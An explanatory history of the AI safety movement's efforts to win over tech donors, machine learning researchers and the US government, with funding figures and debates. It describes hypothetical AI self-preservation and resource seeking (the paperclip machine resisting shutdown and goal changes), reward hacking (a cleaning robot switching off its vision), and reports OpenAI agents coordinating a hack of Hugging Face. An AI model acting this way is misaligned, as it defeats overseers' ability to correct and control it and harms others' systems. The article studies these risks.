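# How the AI safety movement sought influence: Silicon Valley funders, machine learning researchers and the US government

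## Who were the AI safety advocates, and what did they want from other people?

The AI safety movement is a network of researchers, donors, writers and campaigners who try to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. The worst dangers they consider are existential risks, which could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. The network has no membership and no single leader. It began around 2000 with a handful of people, few of whom worked in AI. Over the next 25 years, advocates sought help especially from rich technology donors, the researchers who build AI systems, and the US government.

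*Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper that criticises the movement, calls it an "epistemic community" whose members share a concern with long-term and catastrophic risk, a set of methods, and many of the same funders. The paper takes the term from an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), the ethnography describes a close-knit group that relies heavily on trust and reputation and has more influence over policy than its size would suggest.

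Other people also use the term "AI safety", which causes some confusion. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, where safety means protection from faulty or discriminatory systems in ordinary use, with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill where it mainly means preventing mass casualties and very large financial damage. The people in this history mostly use the term in the California bill's sense. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* (Campos and Schiff) distinguishes them from the "AI ethics" community, which concentrates on bias, transparency and power, but adds that the two camps share several worries and that the line between them is rough.

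### The argument

Parts of the case are much older than the movement. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that as machines grew more capable, they might come to dominate people. Five years later the mathematician I. J. Good described how it could happen quickly. A machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better successor, which could do the same. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He thought the first such machine could be the last invention people need ever make. His condition, which is the movement's subject, was "that the machine is docile enough" to tell people how to control it, as quoted in the *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology.

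In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard explanation for why the machine might not be docile, which consists of two claims. One is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. Bostrom had already supplied the best-known illustration in 2003, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Greater intelligence would make such a machine better at making paperclips but would not lead it to drop the goal as silly.

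Bostrom's other claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that systems with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate goals. Steve Omohundro had argued in 2008 that any sufficiently advanced AI would tend to preserve itself and acquire resources. The paperclip machine, for example, would stop making paperclips if its engineers switched it off, make fewer if they rewrote its goal, and make more if it had more metal, energy and money. So it would try to prevent shutdown and changes to its goal, and to gain control of resources, even though nobody had programmed anything like fear or greed into it.

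Together, the two claims imply that somebody has to work out how to make an AI system pursue the goals people intend, a problem researchers now call alignment, before anybody builds a system capable enough to resist correction. Engineers usually learn from failures and do better on the next attempt, but if a system like that has the wrong goal, there may be no next attempt.

The argument so far establishes only a possibility. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history of the Oxford institute where he and Bostrom worked, concludes that high intelligence does not guarantee moral behaviour, and that there are reasons to expect dangerous behaviour unless designers work to avoid it. This leaves open how likely the designers are to fail. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an attack on the movement's political judgement,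 lists the premises that a full case for alarm needs. Superintelligence must be possible and practical to build, close to all-powerful by human standards, and hostile to human interests by default. Alignment must be achievable, but only through very difficult engineering. Current research methods must be able to produce superintelligence, and recent chatbots must be a large step towards it. Many people accept some of these premises and reject others.

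Eric Drexler, who worked at the Oxford institute, objected in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) to the picture of a single agent with goals of its own. He argued that engineers and companies are more likely to build many specialised AI services, which could supply the benefits of superintelligence with fewer of the risks. If he is right, instrumental convergence is less of a concern, since a system that carries out a bounded task and stops has little reason to preserve itself. The strength of this objection depends on whether people will settle for such systems when more independent ones are available.

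### The founding bodies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. "The Singularity" was a popular name for Good's intelligence explosion. The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. According to MIRI, its original purpose was to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI.

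Accounts differ on when the institute changed course. MIRI places Yudkowsky's recognition of the alignment problem between 2000 and 2003, while Campos and Schiff date the institute's turn to 2005. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, the institute's stated purpose in its tax filings was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" until 2006. These dates are consistent if the worry came early but the institute still hoped for some years to build the safe machine itself. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a later summary by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives the aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. The change matters because a group that expects somebody else to build the machine has to persuade them, rather than find the programmers and money to build it itself.

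Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years. The money came from James Martin, who had just given the university more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. According to *The Misfit Prodigy*, only a small portion of it went to FHI. For several years the institute's staff worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement. AI became its main focus only after 2009, when a chapter Bostrom was writing for a book on existential risk grew into a separate book, the bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014).

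The movement met online. In November 2006 the economist Robin Hanson, an FHI associate, started the blog Overcoming Bias with FHI's involvement, and Yudkowsky wrote a long series of essays there. LessWrong, a forum that opened in 2009, grew out of those essays, and the community around the two sites became known as the rationalists. Landau-Taylor points out that the essays were mainly about how to think better and that AI was only a secondary topic, but readers absorbed the ideas about AI too. Many of today's prominent safety researchers credit Yudkowsky's writing with drawing them into the field, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*.

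Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, took its name in 2011. It developed in Oxford around the philosophers Toby Ord, who also worked at FHI, and William MacAskill. An early paper by Ord showed that health programmes in poor countries differ in cost-effectiveness by many orders of magnitude, so a donor who doesn't compare them can easily lose 99% of the good their gift could have done. If the comparison includes everyone who might live in future, even a modest reduction in the chance of extinction starts to look highly cost-effective. Effective altruists began with poverty, infectious disease and animal welfare. Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* described in October 2023 how, over the previous few years, they had come to stress the long-term future and the disruption that superintelligence might bring.

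### What they lacked

By the late 2000s this circle had a developed argument but few staff and little money. FHI had three salaried researchers besides its director. Its main backer, the Oxford school that Martin had endowed, gave it £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012. Sandberg recalls that staff sometimes took on less relevant research to pay the bills. The Singularity Institute depended on a small group of private donors.

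The field also lacked scientific standing. Sandberg writes that academic funders prefer research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home discipline, and FHI began with none of these. Campos and Schiff report a common criticism that only a minority of the people at the two institutes had a background in technical AI research, so their concepts might fit real systems badly. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared the reaction to people's suspicion of someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

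A charity in California or a research group in a philosophy faculty also could not force anyone to do anything. This mattered because the danger lay in what other people would build, and a perfect solution to alignment would achieve nothing if they ignored it. Even a well-meaning developer might ignore it. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, and found that a winner-takes-all prize can push them to put speed ahead of safety. Persuading developers one at a time might therefore fail, because the careful ones would lose the race.

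Each of the three audiences had something on this list. Donors had money, and the advocates asked them to pay for research that no ordinary funder would support. Machine learning researchers, who build and study systems that learn from data, had scientific authority and direct access to those systems. The advocates wanted them to accept alignment as a respectable technical problem and work on it. The US government could impose duties on every American company at once, which no donor or researcher could do.

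The advocates never agreed on what exactly the government should do with that power. Landau-Taylor finds that some favour legal safety benchmarks, while others dismiss these as cover for the companies. He finds them split over China too, with some wanting export controls to keep the West ahead and others wanting a treaty. He sees little common ground beyond the wish to slow development down.

For a long time, AI safety advocates did not try to win over the general public. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes years of work behind closed doors with researchers, executives and policymakers. The advocates avoided publicity partly because they feared that wide attention could set off a race to build the technology they were warning about.

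### Three waves

In rough outline, the advocates turned to these audiences one after another. From about 2000 to 2014 their main effort went into finding donors and sympathetic technology entrepreneurs. From about 2014 to 2022 it went into machine learning, with a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016 as early landmarks. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 the effort shifted towards Washington, where in 2023 the government issued an executive order on AI and created an AI Safety Institute. (Other writers divide the same years by the movement's own stages of growth.)

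The dates mark the middle of each wave, and the waves overlap a good deal. Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, spoke at an FHI conference in January 2011, well before researchers became the main audience. FHI opened a programme on the governance of AI in 2017. In 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT was released, Open Philanthropy, by then the field's largest donor, committed $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University in Washington.

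Most of the donors' money probably arrived after the years in which donors were the main target. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a dataset of 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, lists almost no itemised grants before 2014, but about $128 million for 2014 to 2019 and about $242 million for 2022 and 2023 alone. The pre-2014 figure is too low, since it omits even the £1.3 million that FHI received from its Oxford backer, but the gap is so wide that the pattern probably holds.

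### Five levels of influence

Whether any of this worked depends on what counts as influence. The scale below is original to this history.

- Attention: the audience knows the argument and discusses it, if only to reject it.
- Agreement: a substantial part of the audience holds that the risk is real and deserves work.
- Resources: the audience provides money, staff, computing power or official posts.
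- Changed conduct: people who build or govern AI act differently from the way they would otherwise have acted.
- The intended outcome: the danger from advanced AI is lower than it would have been without the campaign.

To decide whether the movement changed people's conduct or achieved its intended outcome, one has to judge what would have happened without it, and most of the serious disputes are about that judgement. Campos and Schiff add that advocates get little feedback on whether a strategy is working, because some of the events they fear lie in the future. Success at one level also does not always bring success at the next. A donor, for example, may accept the whole argument about the power of AI and conclude that the safest course is to build it first.

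The two oldest institutes have judged the same campaign in nearly opposite ways. When it closed in April 2024, the Future of Humanity Institute wrote with some pride that leading AI companies, government agencies and specialised research centres were now working on topics once confined to the margins of one philosophy department. MIRI also claims a central part in building the field, but adds that "our efforts failed to prevent the current emergency." It believes that companies are on course to build smarter-than-human AI before anyone has solved alignment, and that the only reasonable response is to stop.

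FHI judged the campaign by the attention, agreement and resources it had gained, and by that measure it had done remarkably well. MIRI considered it a failure because it judged the campaign by the outcome. That verdict depends on MIRI's very pessimistic estimate of the danger, and somebody who thinks the risk is smaller would be less categorical about failure. But FHI's measure is inadequate even if the risk is smaller, because a company can employ many safety researchers and still build a system that it cannot control.

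## How did the movement win over Silicon Valley donors?

The movement's largest donors made their money in software, the internet or cryptocurrency, and advocates reached many of them in much the same way. Long online essays attracted technically minded readers, and the writers met investors at a yearly conference. Advocates then persuaded interested investors to donate through private conversations, sometimes over several years.

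### Essays, summits and conversations

The lessons in reasoning on Overcoming Bias and LessWrong tended to appeal to programmers. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007, later directed far more money than any of the early donors gave. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he recalled that he liked the attempt to spell out one's reasons for a belief, often using Bayes's rule, a formula for how far new evidence should shift a probability. He also felt at home in a style that put intense discussion ahead of politeness.

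The conference was the Singularity Summit, which the Singularity Institute first helped stage at Stanford University in 2006. It covered the future of technology in general, and speakers such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil were much more hopeful about AI than the institute was. This probably helped with fundraising, since investors could enjoy the Summit and donate to its organizers without accepting their warnings.

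Karnofsky's case is a well-documented example of personal persuasion. In 2007 he began meeting people from the circle around the blogs, among them Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman, who pointed him to Bostrom's argument that reducing existential risk was the most promising way to do good. GiveWell's readers kept asking him to evaluate the Singularity Institute. In 2011 Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and co-founder of Skype, took up the argument with him in an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published. Tallinn quoted a Google developer who had urged AI developers to listen to Yudkowsky, "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". Tallinn also hoped for research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut a system down if it strayed from expected behaviour. He conceded that nobody could tell how valuable such tools were so long before anyone needed them, and Karnofsky answered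 that this was exactly his problem.

### Thiel, Tallinn and Musk

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and an early investor in Facebook, was the Singularity Institute's lead donor. Yudkowsky introduced him to the founders of DeepMind, and Thiel became that company's first investor. It is unclear how far he agreed with the institute. Karnofsky, who had watched him speak at Summits, could find no public statement in which he endorsed its specific views. Thiel seemed to think that faster innovation was good across the board, which is an odd position for somebody who expects advanced AI to be catastrophic by default. He appears to have last given money in this area in 2015, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*. If Karnofsky read him correctly, the advocates had won Thiel's money without convincing him of their views, and it isn't surprising that he stopped giving.

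Tallinn accepted the argument and took up the cause. Open Philanthropy describes him as a major donor to the institute who later co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute. From 2017 he funded a grants programme at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which handed it over to the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2019. His grantmaking rose to between $15 million and $20 million in 2021, much of it for AI safety. He had made a pledge in 2020, and the price of the cryptocurrency ether had then risen steeply.

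Elon Musk began to speak publicly about the danger of AI in 2014. In 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit that the MIT professor Max Tegmark had co-founded. This was more than 18 times the Singularity Institute's budget for 2009. The Future of Life Institute invited researchers to submit proposals for the money, so people with no connection to the movement's original circle could apply. Musk also helped found OpenAI at the end of 2015.

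Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna became the largest donors, but they started out wanting to give away most of their fortune without having settled on AI or any other single cause. Their foundation, Good Ventures, searched for causes with GiveWell in a project that became Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky ran it, and he and his colleagues designed its process so that a few key individuals, including him, had major influence over which causes and grants it chose. Anyone who wanted this money for AI safety therefore had to convince Karnofsky, who in 2012 was the Singularity Institute's most careful critic.

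### Karnofsky's case against the Singularity Institute

Karnofsky had never thought the subject silly. In a 2010 post for GiveWell, he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and upsides, and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. But he didn't think the Singularity Institute was a good place to donate. On 11 May 2012 he explained why at length in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, which he posted on LessWrong, where the institute's own supporters would read it.

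The institute hoped to develop a theory of "Friendliness", a way to give a vastly powerful machine a goal in harmony with what humans want. Karnofsky replied that such a machine would be extremely dangerous even if its builders had done everything the institute asked. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if they had a formal argument for the machine's safety that they believed was airtight, and a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it. The proof might contain a mistake or rest on a faulty definition of safety. Or the goal might be fine while the machine's picture of the world was flawed in a way that showed up only later. Cryptographers still make errors of this kind after decades of work on security proofs, and the machine's builders would get only one attempt, with no experiment beforehand.

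Karnofsky's best-known objection concerned the difference between a tool and an agent. A tool such as Google Maps scores many routes and displays the best, and the driver decides whether to take it. He described software of this kind as calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the data it has, and then reporting the result to a person. An agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action. He thought that nearly all existing software could run in the reporting mode, that a very intelligent system could too, and that a system in this mode would have no motive to deceive anybody. It could even help people solve the Friendliness problem. He complained that the institute assumed advanced AI would be an agent, and that by working towards a Friendly agent it was promoting the more dangerous design.

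He anticipated the objection that somebody would build an agent anyway, to gain power before their rivals. He answered that such a person would already be ignoring ordinary caution and was unlikely to slow down for Friendliness theory. If this was the worry, he argued, the world needed security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

Karnofsky also thought the institute's scenario depended on too many specific things happening together, including a sudden jump from ordinary software to a machine that surpassed people at everything. He argued that if specialised programs improved step by step, they might change the world so much that any theory written in 2012 would be useless by the time it mattered. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. He also thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between "Friendly" and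 "Unfriendly" goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

The rest of the critique dealt with the organisation, which had won few impressive endorsements and avoided tests that could have proved it wrong. Its staff seemed to believe they were unusually rational, but had few achievements to support this. They spent much of their time on LessWrong posts and rationality training, which had little obvious connection to AI. In 2009 the institute had also lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

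Some supporters told Karnofsky that none of this mattered, because the stakes were so high that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation. He rejected this argument as "Pascal's Mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. However unlikely the promise is, the stranger can raise the reward until handing over the wallet seems worthwhile. Leading figures at the institute, including Yudkowsky, rejected the argument too. Karnofsky advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money aside until a better organisation appeared.

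The institute took this well. Luke Muehlhauser, its new executive director, conceded that the complaints were either correct or ones that the institute had never answered in clear writing. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he recalled phoning the institute's advisors, most of whom told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice before. Yudkowsky admitted that he had lacked the ability to run the organisation and had known it. He conceded little about tools, however, arguing that calling a system a tool makes it sound safer in English but hardly makes the underlying mathematics easier to get right. A systems administrator in the same discussion said that when he writes a program that answers a question reliably, he soon lets it act on the answer by itself, because he doesn't want to keep being interrupted.

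The administrator turned out to be a good guide to what companies would do. By 2026 programmers were handing whole tasks to AI agents, and a group of OpenAI's agents had coordinated a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face over several days. Karnofsky's distrust of a theory that nobody could test has held up better, since much of the safety research that donors later funded consists of experiments on existing systems.

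### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Four years after the critique, Karnofsky argued that AI risk was an outstanding opportunity for philanthropy. He said the biggest change was in how he explained experts' silence. In 2012 he had assumed that every important topic has a community of people who know it well. He therefore thought that if computer scientists ignored the institute's arguments, they probably had good counterarguments they weren't bothering to state. His best guess was that these had to do with tools and agents.

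In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked in AI. He got the impression that their colleagues were uninterested in the subject, or afraid of looking unserious, but had no particular reason for dismissing it. His team began a brief investigation in January 2014, before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out.

The book contained little new to anyone who had followed the debate, since Bostrom drew largely on ideas from his own institute and Yudkowsky's. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and found its message very similar to what the Singularity Institute had been saying without much success, though clearer and more careful. It attracted a great deal of favourable attention, some from public figures, though he would have confidently predicted that AI researchers would ignore it or tear it apart. Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that there was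 a "value alignment problem". Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, none of the AI researchers he read used his tool argument, and friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. The book therefore mostly gave the argument a respectable form and publicly tested whether experts had an answer to it.

The Puerto Rico conference of January 2015 finally persuaded Karnofsky, though he had other reasons too. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward, seemed to make agents easier to build than tools, and the newer learning systems were much harder to inspect than he had expected software to be. The Singularity Institute, by then called MIRI, was also better run. After Musk gave $10 million, Karnofsky worried for a while that the cause had become too popular to need him. But Open Philanthropy decided to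 add money to the same grants competition, and hired Daniel Dewey to survey the field. In May 2016, after advocates had spent about nine years trying to persuade him, Karnofsky announced in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the subject would be a major priority that year. He was concerned with "transformative AI", which he defined as AI that brings about a change at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

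Karnofsky had guessed that experts had strong objections they weren't voicing, but when the book and the conference gave them every chance to raise some, they didn't. That is decent evidence against his guess but weaker evidence for the argument itself, because researchers who had barely thought about the question would have had no good objections whether or not the argument was sound. Karnofsky concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody he knew of had clearly thought harder about the issues than Bostrom and MIRI's staff. He also resolved to give more weight to arguments that were popular among effective altruists. This may well have been reasonable, but it left hardly anyone outside the movement whose disagreement could change the views of the field's largest funder.

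### Hits-based giving

GiveWell had made its name by recommending charities it described as proven, cost-effective and scalable. AI safety was none of these. Open Philanthropy used a different standard, which Karnofsky called hits-based giving, where a funder accepts that most of its grants will achieve little as long as a few achieve an enormous amount.

Suppose a foundation makes ten grants of $1 million each. Nine achieve nothing, and the tenth does as much good as $100 million spent on an ordinary charity. Together, the grants do ten times as much good as the same $10 million would have done at an ordinary charity. A funder who judged each grant by its likelihood of success would have rejected all ten.

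Venture capitalists put money into many young companies, expect to lose most of it, and rely on one or two that grow a thousandfold. They are used to backing people without credentials, and to the idea that the best investments look foolish to nearly everyone else at first. A tiny institute with a strange theory about the most important event in history was therefore a familiar sort of proposal. The lack of other funders, which would put off a cautious foundation, meant that the opportunity might be cheap. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), Karnofsky argued that hits-based philanthropy depends on many judgment calls, and likened a change in his own views to a change of outlook among the leaders of an investment firm.

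The approach differs from the "even a tiny chance" argument in relying on much larger chances. A foundation that expects one grant in ten to succeed can check after a few years whether it was roughly right, which nobody can do with a probability of one in a billion. But bad venture capitalists eventually run out of money, because their companies fail and their clients leave, while an AI safety donor trying to prevent a catastrophe that may be decades off can fund the wrong things for years without finding out. Karnofsky himself had warned in 2012 that complex plans usually fail without feedback.

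### The sums, from 2009 to 2026

Open Philanthropy's conversion changed the scale of the field. It quickly became the main grantmaker, and took the name Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, reports that it committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. The figures for smaller funders are less reliable. Several come from *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 newsletter article whose total for Coefficient Giving is much too low, so they show the rough scale at best.

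| Period | Funder | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Singularity Institute (its whole budget) | $541,080 | Karnofsky |
| 2015 | Elon Musk | $10 million | Campos and Schiff |
| 2016 to 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $330 million in total | Campos and Schiff |
| 2019 to 2026 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $150 million in total | *Who Funds the Watchdogs* |
| 2022 | FTX Future Fund | about $32 million a year | *Who Funds the Watchdogs* |
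| Up to 2026 | Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors | $198 million in total | *Who Funds the Watchdogs* |
| 2024 | Coefficient Giving | $168 million | Coefficient Giving |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Coefficient Giving |
| 2026 | Coefficient Giving | over $1 billion expected | Coefficient Giving |

The rows don't add up to a total for the field, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund also pays for work on other subjects and the three latest figures for Coefficient Giving cover only part of its AI work.

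The FTX Future Fund shows how quickly such funding can disappear. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was one of effective altruism's leading proponents and financial backers. His fund began paying for AI safety work in 2022, but FTX collapsed that November and the fund ended with it, leaving the future of its projects uncertain. The movement's reputation also suffered. Bankman-Fried was later sentenced to 25 years in prison for fraud. The annual figure in the table is a guess at what the field lost, since the fund did not last a full year.

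The next wave of money may be far larger. Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reported that the company's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their holdings. At the listing price, that pledge is worth $112 billion. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it matches its employees' gifts of stock. Many of its 5,300 employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) stresses that this is a projection and depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public.

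Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) reports that many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that favours global health as well as AI safety. Charities that work on extreme poverty and animal welfare are already preparing for donations, and at least one co-founder plans to give to a US government savings programme for children.

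The money also depends on the success of the industry it is supposed to make safer. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely it was that the leading AI companies would lose 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person who replied would have guessed at least 10%. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz, too, have much of their wealth in AI, so a crash could hit nearly every large donor at once. Another person who replied was less worried, because safety funding may matter much less if AI has stalled.

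### What a few donors did to the research

Open Philanthropy's arrival gave one side an advantage in a dispute over method. MIRI's researchers believed that alignment was extremely difficult and that AI might improve very suddenly, so they wanted to work out the theory first. Karnofsky and the researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano expected more gradual progress and thought the technical problems were more tractable. They preferred to experiment on the best systems available. Campos and Schiff argue that power shifted towards this second group from 2015, and that it is hard to overstate how much Open Philanthropy's money helped spread its strategic preferences through the field. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million and OpenAI $30 million.

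That comparison probably exaggerates the effect, since a small group of theorists could not have spent $30 million sensibly. Experimental work would have grown anyway, because learning systems were becoming good enough to be worth experimenting on. Still, the donors' preferences affected who could make a career in the field. Open Philanthropy paid for conferences, fellowships, internships and training for young researchers, and people who shared its assumptions could find a post more easily than people who thought the whole approach was mistaken. Campos and Schiff mention a common criticism that AI safety had become a "near-monoculture", although they attribute this partly to the rationalist culture that predated the large donations.

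Coefficient Giving now creates organisations as well as choosing among existing ones. In 2026 it approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant, for Resolution, a new body under Geoffrey Irving that will do rigorous alignment research. Twelve days after a first conversation, it also approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. A typical grant now needs the active approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* explains that Coefficient Giving closed one of its open calls for proposals to free staff for this work, though it would have preferred to keep the call open as well. Headhunting tends to favour people the grantmakers already know, so closing an open call makes it harder for strangers with unfashionable ideas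 to get a hearing.

A founder of Coordinal Research, a project that failed, wrote in May 2026 that there was "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them", and that the field was producing too little work that nobody else would do. Coordinal had asked Coefficient Giving for $1 million and been turned down. As a disappointed applicant he wasn't neutral, and a good funder has to refuse most requests, but his complaint would carry less weight if he could have applied to another funder of the same size.

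Reliance on a few large grants also makes budgets erratic. Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, reported $10 million in revenue for 2023 and $22,060 for 2024. The drop looks worse than it was, since American charities often record a grant of several years all at once, and Redwood went on spending about $2.9 million from its reserves. In 2026 Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million for it over two years. A laboratory can hardly plan well if its income moves like this, and it has good reason to stay on terms with the funder who can restore it. (Critics add that some of the donors hold stakes in the companies under study.)

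Coefficient Giving has been trying to bring in other donors. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the money it directed from sources other than Good Ventures more than doubled in 2025, and it now advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions to give. Having more donors protects grantees if one donor's fortune collapses, as happened with FTX. It does less to diversify research, because donors who take the same advice tend to fund the same work.

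## How did machine learning researchers come to take the risk seriously, and how many do?

Donors could pay for alignment research, but in the early 2010s most of the people who understood learning systems didn't want to do it. The arguments for it came from outsiders, mainly a self-taught writer and a philosopher, who described ideal agents with "final goals". Such goals had no obvious counterpart in a program that sorts photographs. The arguments also concerned machines that nobody knew how to build, so researchers could not run experiments on the problem or easily publish papers about it. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, said in 2015 that he didn't worry about AI turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars.

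AI researchers also had a professional reason to avoid the subject. They had lost much of their funding in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, after promising far more than they could deliver, and talk of superhuman machines sounded like another such promise.

### Insiders, letters and grants

Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley, had a standing that nobody at MIRI could match, because he and Peter Norvig had written the textbook from which a generation of students learned AI. In 2014 he began to argue publicly that the danger was real, and he put it in terms of optimisation, which every machine learning researcher studies. A system that maximises a quantity that depends on only some of the things in the world will often push the other things to extreme values, and if people care about one of them, the result may be terrible. Bostrom's paperclip machine illustrates the same problem.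 Russell also liked to point out that civil engineers don't treat "bridges that don't fall down" as a special subject. He thought AI researchers should likewise regard control of their machines as an ordinary part of their field.

Russell also offered a line of research. Programmers usually give a machine a fixed goal. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which he and his Berkeley colleagues proposed in 2016, the machine's goal is to satisfy a person's wishes, but it starts out uncertain what they are and has to learn them from what the person does. Such a machine has a reason to let somebody switch it off, because the attempt is evidence that it is doing something the person doesn't want. The reason gets weaker as the machine becomes more certain of the person's wishes. In the same year Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, with $5.6 million from Open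 Philanthropy.

The Future of Life Institute's Puerto Rico conference in January 2015, which helped to convert Karnofsky, was meant largely for AI researchers. The institute kept journalists out so that people could speak freely. The resulting open letter called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and did not mention extinction. More than 8,000 people eventually signed it, among them Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who later shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning. LeCun became the best-known critic of the movement's fears, so a signature on the letter is poor evidence that the signer shared them. But the letter made it respectable to call safety a research topic, and Musk's $10 million provided grants for the work. Nearly 300 teams applied, and the institute funded 37 of them that summer.

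Two years later the institute held a second conference at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on limits to genetic engineering in 1975. The participants drafted principles for AI, and the organisers kept the 23 that at least 90% of participants supported. These went further than the letter by including strict controls on AI systems that improve or copy themselves, and planning against catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to their "expected impact". Someone who thought the expected impact was nil could still accept that wording, and none of the principles were binding.

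Advocates also tried to win over people at the start of their careers. In 2016, researchers began holding workshops on reliable machine learning at the main conferences, where students could present safety papers to possible employers. Open Philanthropy started a fellowship for doctoral students in 2018. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs junior researchers with mentors in alignment, have grown about twentyfold in three years, and that it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Saphra, who compared the old suspicion to a fear of religious recruiters, says safety is now a "super, super hot topic" among students.

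Much of the movement, meanwhile, stopped trying to reach academic machine learning researchers. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities had given him for not publishing at machine learning conferences. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, and were too busy.

### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

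*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which appeared in June 2016, was the movement's most successful attempt to put its worry into the field's own language. Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, which made them hard to dismiss as outsiders. They wrote that public debate had dwelt on extreme scenarios, such as superintelligent agents with the wrong goal. They thought that invoking these scenarios led to vague speculation and that the subject could be discussed productively without them. They wrote instead about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend, and listed five problems that researchers could start experimenting on at once, illustrating each with a fictional office-cleaning robot.

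- **Avoiding negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- **Avoiding reward hacking:** its designers reward it when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** it should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it can't ask a person about every object.
- **Safe exploration:** it should try out new ways to mop, but never by putting a wet mop into an electrical socket.
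- **Robustness to distributional shift:** habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

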